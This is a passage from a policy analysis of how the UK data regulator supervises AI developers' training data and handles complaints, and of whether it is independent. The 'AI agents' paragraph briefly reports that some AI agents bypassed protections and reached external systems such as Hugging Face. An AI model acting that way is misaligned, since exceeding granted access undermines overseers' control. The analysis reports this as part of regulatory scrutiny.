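The Meta example is weaker than he suggests, because Meta paused training in the UK too. It resumed in the EU in May 2025, about eight months later than in the UK. It still relied on legitimate interests and offered an opt-out, so EU residents got a longer delay but no right to be asked for consent. The X example is stronger. Ireland's data protection regulator took the company to court over its training data and obtained a binding commitment. The ICO has not taken any comparable step against a foundation model developer.

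### Eleven developers under supervision

In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise the developers of foundation models. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data.

The Information Commission, which news reports still called the ICO, announced the results on 8 October 2026. Ten of the companies had "made, or committed to make" changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists three types of change: clearer information for the public, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

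The phrase "made, or committed to make" combines finished work with promises. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives one example of each:

- Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products. The policy now explains the separate purposes for which it uses personal data at each stage of developing a model.
- Apple has promised to update its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, the document in which a company works through the three-part test. It will add its purposes for using training data, its safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude some data.

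Both examples are changes to documents. They matter because people can't object to a use of their data they have never heard of, and a written assessment gives the regulator something to check. But neither shows a company removing personal data from a training set or a model. The stronger ways of exercising rights would be a better sign of progress, if they work on already-trained models.

The Information Commission says it is monitoring whether the companies keep their commitments. It has also warned that it will intervene where organisations "proceed without adequate safeguards" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). As with Facewatch, however, the commitments are not binding orders. A public, dated list of each company's promises would make this kind of supervision much more convincing.

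### Can a model contain personal data?

The October report also covers whether a foundation model can itself contain personal data. If a model does, people's rights over that data apply to the model as well as the training set, and an order to delete the data could cover both. Otherwise, those rights apply only to the training set, and a developer can delete that data and keep using the model.

The ICO had already accepted in December 2024 that a model may contain personal data. It said developers must be able to meet people's requests about the training data and, where a model contains personal data, about "the trained model itself". Some technology trade bodies had argued that data in a model is not personal data if the developer cannot tell whom it relates to. The ICO replied that developers must judge case by case whether they can identify someone, and must let people supply more information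 to help.

Later evidence supports the ICO's view. Poireault writes that the regulator now sees a growing number of reports showing that people can extract training data from models, which may include email signatures and passwords. If a model can reproduce someone's email signature, it contains their data in the sense that matters to them.

Sensitive data creates a further problem because the law prohibits the use of "special category" data, such as information about a person's health, religion or sexuality, unless an additional legal condition is met. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson, a data protection lawyer at the firm Bird & Bird, points out that none of the available conditions fits model training neatly. Yet anyone who scrapes the web on a large scale is likely to collect such data. European regulators have proposed a partial solution in draft guidelines, under which sensitive data that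 a developer collects by accident may be exempt from the strict prohibition in some cases. Among other things, the developer must not have been able to easily know about the data beforehand and must take steps to stop it spreading.

### The Grok investigation

The eleventh company in the programme was xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. In January 2026 users found that its chatbot, Grok, would turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. The victims included women, politicians and reportedly children, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). The images spread quickly on X.

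The ICO opened formal investigations in February into X.AI and X Internet Unlimited Company, the business behind X in Europe. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in enough protection against harmful images. It paused its supervision of xAI under the programme. Stan reports that the investigation was still under way on 8 October 2026.

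The ICO's action over Grok is its most serious so far against a foundation model developer, and it counts against the claim that the regulator will only ever talk to such companies. It is weaker evidence about training data, because the ICO acted after a public scandal over Grok's output, while Open Rights Group mainly complains about the data companies take before anyone sees a result. In April 2025, nine months before the scandal, Ireland's regulator had opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

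### Was engagement the better choice?

The regulator argues that talking to companies changes their products sooner, and for more people, than litigation would. The record supports the claim about speed. Meta paused within weeks of announcing its plans, before it had trained on UK users' posts, while the ICO's fine against Clearview for scraping faces is still in the courts after four years. An early pause also keeps the data out of the model, which a later fine cannot do.

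The claim about numbers is much weaker. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026) stated that an estimated 18 million people in the UK use AI, and that these users will benefit from changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. The figure covers all AI users in the country and does not measure how many people used the three companies' products, noticed a change or exercised a right. It also leaves out people who never use AI but whose posts or photographs helped to train it, and they have the most to gain from stricter rules on training data. The claim came nine months before the announcement about the ten developers, so it is not evidence for the supervision programme either.

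The same page does not specify what Microsoft changed. In May 2024 the ICO publicly questioned the company about Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots. Microsoft then delayed Recall and made it optional, but security researchers had also criticised it fiercely, so the ICO can claim only part of the credit.

Critics can cite the regulator's own statements. In October 2026 the Information Commission acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for complying with data protection law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. A small company that found the law technically difficult could hardly expect the regulator to raise its difficulties with ministers. The ICO had warned almost two years before that announcement that some of this training activity might be unlawful. None of its known UK GDPR fines from April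 2023 to March 2026 concerned training data, and the October announcement included promises and news of an open investigation but no penalty.

This restraint is defensible. If the regulator applied the law at its strictest, it might have to order most of the leading AI models out of the UK. An unelected body has good reason to want Parliament's view before doing something so drastic, and the companies behind the models would appeal.

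That defence does not cover transparency, where the charge of softness is fair. Removing a person's data from a trained model is hard, but companies can describe where their training data came from and give people a working way to object before training begins without much difficulty. The ICO found serious transparency failings in 2024 and could have issued enforcement notices limited to those failings, without putting any model at risk of deletion. It chose to negotiate, and in October 2026 companies were still promising clearer information.

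### AI agents

The Information Commission has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. It did so after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. It took evidence on the risks until 20 November 2026 and will use that evidence in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

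## Is the regulator independent, and who can hold it to account?

Open Rights Group says the ICO holds back because it is too close to government and industry, and because almost nobody can make it act. Fixing one problem would not fix the other, because a fully independent regulator could still ignore people's complaints, and a court could hold the regulator to account even while ministers were putting pressure on it.

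### The duty to consider growth

Under the Deregulation Act 2015, many UK regulators, including the Information Commissioner's Office, must consider the desirability of promoting economic growth, but they need not put it first.

Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues argue that the ICO misread this duty by treating enforcement as harmful to innovation. They quote the government's guidance that the duty "does not legitimise non-compliance with other duties or objectives". The guidance also describes rule-breaking as bad for growth, because companies that ignore the law gain an advantage over those that pay to obey it.

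The critics are right about the guidance but have little evidence that the ICO misread it. They point to a draft ICO enforcement policy from 2021 that discussed growth without mentioning fair competition. They do not identify a case that the ICO dropped for the sake of growth.

Critics of the ICO's independence can also point to its letters to ministers. In January 2025 it promised the government five initiatives to support growth. A year later the ICO (2026) reported back to the prime minister, describing its "long-standing work as a regulator to enable economic growth". Some of the initiatives are routine, such as training for small firms, but others would loosen the rules. Slaughter and May explain that the ICO is designing a scheme, which would need legislation, to exempt companies from specific requirements for a limited time while they test new ideas. It is also advising ministers on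 which kinds of online advertising should no longer require consent. It is odd for the body that enforces a law to spend so much effort on exceptions to it, even if a regulator is well placed to spot pointless rules.

In January 2026 Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle, then the science and business secretaries, wrote to 19 regulators, including the ICO (Kendall and Kyle, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, 2026). In the template letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), they asked each regulator to publish a plan by May and to report every year on how it had enabled AI-driven growth. They suggested clearer guidance, data sets for developers, and sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, but did not mention enforcement.

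In its reply, published on 29 May, the ICO (2026) promised a code of practice on AI, guidance on AI agents, support for consumers and, later, a fuller AI strategy. Linkomies, in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*, adds that the ICO will help small firms and public bodies check AI tools before they buy them. All of this is guidance or advice. Ministers had also written that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it, so the ICO could easily have included enforcement in the plan.

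Despite the growth agenda, the ICO has acted against technology companies. In February 2026, within weeks of its letter to the prime minister, it fined Reddit and opened its investigations into Grok.

### How close is the regulator to ministers and industry?

Campaigners trace the political influence to 2021, when Boris Johnson's government was recruiting a new Commissioner, a job that went to John Edwards. According to delli Santi's *The ICO isn’t doing its job* (2026), the vacancy notice said that the Commissioner should "support the government deregulatory agenda". Thirty MPs and peers asked ministers to restart the recruitment.

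The ICO's position on automated decisions changed at about the same time. Johnson's government had proposed abolishing people's right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by software, such as a dismissal from work. Under Edwards's predecessor, Elizabeth Denham, the ICO opposed this and suggested extending the right to partly automated decisions. *Wanted* (delli Santi, 2026) says the ICO quickly shelved that position once Edwards took over. The DUA Act later allowed fully automated decisions in most circumstances, with some safeguards.

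In his evidence to MPs, delli Santi concedes that this kind of correlation does not prove causation. Edwards may simply have agreed with the government. That would still be a concern, because ministers who can choose a regulator that shares their views do not need to pressure it afterwards.

Delli Santi's charge that Edwards disregarded Parliament's will is weaker. When an earlier data protection bill failed in 2024, Edwards told staff that the ICO would see which of the bill's proposals it could adopt without new legislation. Parliament had not voted the bill down. The bill ran out of time when the government called an election.

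In January 2026 the ICO and the government signed a memorandum of understanding on data protection. In its statement on the *Memorandum of Understanding*, the ICO presented the agreement as a government commitment to raise standards after serious breaches, some of which had put lives at risk. But Local Government Lawyer's *Government and ICO agree memorandum of understanding* reports that the text also commits the ICO to supporting the government's ambition to use new technologies to "drive economic growth". Delli Santi objects that ministers have described the relationship as one of "partnership rather than opposition".

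Partnership is a problem if the regulator later has to investigate its partner. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, used travel data to stop child benefit payments to people it believed had moved abroad. Delli Santi says that HMRC wrongly targeted 15,000 families, and that ICO staff attended the meeting where a review board approved the pilot. Their attendance would make an investigation awkward, even though it does not mean they approved the pilot themselves.

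Delli Santi alleges that senior ICO staff often leave to work for companies or sectors they regulated. He names nobody in the article, so it is hard to judge how common this is. He wants a waiting period before senior staff can take such jobs. That would be a sensible precaution even if the problem is rare, though it could make it harder to recruit technical experts.

### What the DUA Act changed

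The ICO was a "corporation sole", meaning one person, the Commissioner, held all its legal powers. At the Information Commission, board members share responsibility for decisions.

Under the DUA Act, the regulator's principal objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in its use. It must also have regard, where relevant, to innovation, competition, the prevention of crime, public and national security, and children's need for specific protection.

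While the bill was before Parliament, delli Santi called several of these considerations "competing and ambivalent objectives" and said they would require the regulator to be lenient. That overstates their effect, because the considerations rank below the principal objective and none requires the regulator to overlook a breach. But they give a cautious regulator more reasons not to act. Open Rights Group wanted the Act to include a clear duty to investigate infringements, but Parliament did not add one.

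Ministers appoint the board's non-executive members and recommend a chair for the King to appoint. They already chose the Commissioner, but their influence now covers most of the board. Open Rights Group wanted a Commons select committee to appoint the non-executives and control the budget instead.

The bill that failed in 2024 would have let ministers influence the regulator's priorities. The DUA Act omits that proposal, but the regulator must consult the Secretary of State before it puts a code of practice to Parliament. Ministers have further influence over the AI code because it needs secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an Act) before it can have statutory force. The ICO said it had "worked closely with government on scope and timelines" for those rules.

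The government says the move does not change the regulator's role, responsibilities or powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). This is accurate, but critics object to who chooses the people who will use those powers. Ministers can also influence a regulator without any formal say over its priorities. Other regulators will have noticed when ministers removed the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority in early 2025 because of concerns about growth.

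### A board without a chair

The ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026) announced the first appointments in July. *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (Markson, 2026) reports that one of the seven, Scott McPherson, was previously a director general at four government departments. Another, Maggie Carver, was deputy chair of the media regulator Ofcom. Decision Marketing, a trade publication, said that all but one of the seven appeared to have "virtually no data protection experience". Non-executives can manage without specialist knowledge because they do not run investigations, but they will depend heavily on advice from the staff whose caution they are supposed to question.

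Paul Arnold is the Information Commission's interim chief executive. Applications for chair closed on 19 August, yet the Commission began work without a chair. On 26 November, DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) still described the board as seven non-executives and an interim chief executive.

Edwards had resigned in June after a workplace investigation, as Computer Weekly's *UK information commissioner John Edwards resigns after HR investigation* (2026) reported. The investigation concerned his conduct, not a dispute over enforcement.

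It led to a wider review by Karon Monaghan KC, an employment and equality barrister. Nandy (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* that Monaghan would examine the regulator's culture, how it deals with concerns, its governance and its relationship with its sponsoring department. The sponsor was previously the science ministry and is now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Monaghan will not reopen the investigation into Edwards or make findings about named individuals. She is due to report in the first quarter of 2027, and the government has promised to publish the report. Her findings could inform the argument about independence, but Nandy did not list enforcement decisions among the subjects of the review.

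### What can someone do if the regulator shelves their complaint?

Someone unhappy with the regulator's response can ask it for an internal review, which should produce an answer within 30 days. After that there are three main legal routes:

- The First-tier Tribunal can order the regulator to make progress on a complaint or report back on it, but cannot overturn its conclusion.
- In a judicial review, the High Court decides whether the regulator acted lawfully. This is complex, and the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs.
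- The person can sue the organisation that misused the data. A court can order it to comply and sometimes award compensation.

The ICO's *The overall approach* emphasises the right to sue, which it says gives people more power than they have in many other areas of regulation, but that right is little help to someone who would have to sue Meta on their own.

The tribunal's limited role was at issue in a case brought by Jim Killock, Open Rights Group's executive director, and Michael Veale, an academic at University College London. They complained to the ICO about real-time bidding in September 2018, according to *Response to the ICO's blog on regulating adtech*. In this system, companies receive data about someone opening a web page and bid within a fraction of a second to show them an advertisement. The ICO found widespread unlawful practices in 2019 but then announced no substantive action.

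In 2021, in a case Killock and Veale brought against the ICO, the Upper Tribunal held that the tribunals could examine how the ICO had handled a complaint but not whether it had reached the right answer. It also endorsed an earlier tribunal's remark that a review of the whole appeals system was "arguably long overdue". The ICO has since advised ministers that many of the problems it identified in 2019 "still exist today".

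The Court of Appeal's 2023 ruling in Delo made it harder to challenge the ICO through judicial review. Ben Delo had asked the payments company Wise for the data it held about him and complained to the ICO when Wise withheld some of it. The ICO considered the correspondence, took the view that Wise had complied, and went no further. The court found this lawful. It held that the ICO had to consider each complaint, but had broad discretion over how far to investigate and did not have to rule definitively on every one.

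Companies such as Clearview and Experian could challenge the substance of the ICO's decisions before the tribunal, which is cheaper than judicial review. Delli Santi wanted complainants to have the same right. He says the government replied that the tribunal was not competent to judge such matters. That is hard to accept, because the tribunal already judges them when companies appeal. The extra caseload is a more serious objection. At the current volume of complaints, if only 2% of complainants appealed, the tribunal would have about 1,500 more cases a year.

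### The 2026 complaints framework

In February 2026 the ICO published new criteria for deciding which complaints to pursue. Under its *Data protection framework*, staff consider how much harm has occurred, how many people it affects, and whether those people had any real choice about handing over their data. They also consider the public interest and the ICO's own priorities. They record some of the remaining complaints "for information purposes" and make no further enquiries.

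Open Rights Group and Good Law Project threatened legal action over the framework. In *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (Good Law Project, June 2026), they said that the ICO shelves any complaint it judges to involve low or moderate harm. The published criteria are less rigid, because a problem that does little harm to each person may still qualify if it affects many people. The ICO has also said that it will avoid blanket policies that exclude whole categories of complaint. But it has warned that even some high-harm cases may have to wait when it is busy.

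Complaints about AI training will test how flexible the framework is. Someone whose old posts were used to train a model would struggle to show a high level of harm, but millions of people may be in the same position. The ICO plans to count complaints about each organisation and consider intervening when they pass a threshold, which could allow it to act on such cases. It had not settled the threshold when it published the plan.

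The ICO's handling of the eVisa system is a discouraging precedent. Migrants need eVisas, which are digital records, to prove their right to live in Britain, and have no practical alternative. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reports that the Home Office received 81,461 enquiries between April and October 2025 about errors that it then had to address. Delli Santi wrote in July 2026 that the ICO had received 851 complaints about the Home Office and had taken no remedial action over eVisas. The problem seems to meet several of the ICO's own criteria.

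In their letter to the ICO, the two groups argued that sorting a complaint is materially different from investigating it. They added that the regulator must generally correct an infringement and that it cannot do so if it never looks for one. The ICO replied that its screening counts as an investigation in law and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that complaints were at a record high.

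Delo helps the ICO because it confirms that the ICO can keep an investigation short. In that case, though, the ICO had at least formed a view on whether Wise had complied. If staff log a complaint without forming any view, the ICO will find it harder to argue that they investigated it. The word "exclusive" is also wrong, because the courts can still review how the ICO uses its discretion.

Good Law Project's figures are less convincing than its legal argument. It contrasts nearly 40,000 complaints "last year" with two fines, but those figures match 2024/25. Both numbers were much higher in the year that had just ended. Most complaints would not justify a fine. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* offers stronger evidence, reporting that the ICO took "regulatory action" in one of 25,582 complaints in 2024, though that figure may leave out cases resolved by informal advice.

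The groups said they would sue if the ICO kept using the framework to ignore valid complaints, but they do not appear to have sued by early December 2026. People normally have three months to seek judicial review, so it is probably too late to challenge the framework's publication. Someone could still challenge a new decision made under it.

### Proposals for outside oversight

Open Rights Group wants Parliament to take over responsibility for the regulator. Commons committees recommended greater independence from government in 2006 and 2014, and the 2006 committee noted that parliaments fund the equivalent bodies in Canada, New Zealand and Scotland. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has proposed a milder reform, giving select committees a veto over appointments to bodies that scrutinise government. Either change would reduce ministers' influence but would not guarantee closer scrutiny,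 since a Commons committee did not open the inquiry into the ICO that campaigners requested in November 2025.

Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues also propose a Data Rights Ombudsman to hear appeals from people whose complaints the regulator has rejected. They model it on the independent body that handles complaints about Britain's financial regulators. The ombudsman could deal with far more cases than the tribunal and would help the people the present system serves worst. Erdos has suggested that the Equality and Human Rights Commission should review the regulator's enforcement record as a whole.

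The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner signs petition to reset the ICO* reports that the Commissioner, Brian Plastow, who oversees police use of biometric data in Scotland, supports Open Rights Group's petition for reform. The petition calls, among other things, for public interest groups to be able to bring challenges on the public's behalf. This would suit disputes over AI training, in which millions of people may have a grievance but few have lost enough to justify going to court alone.
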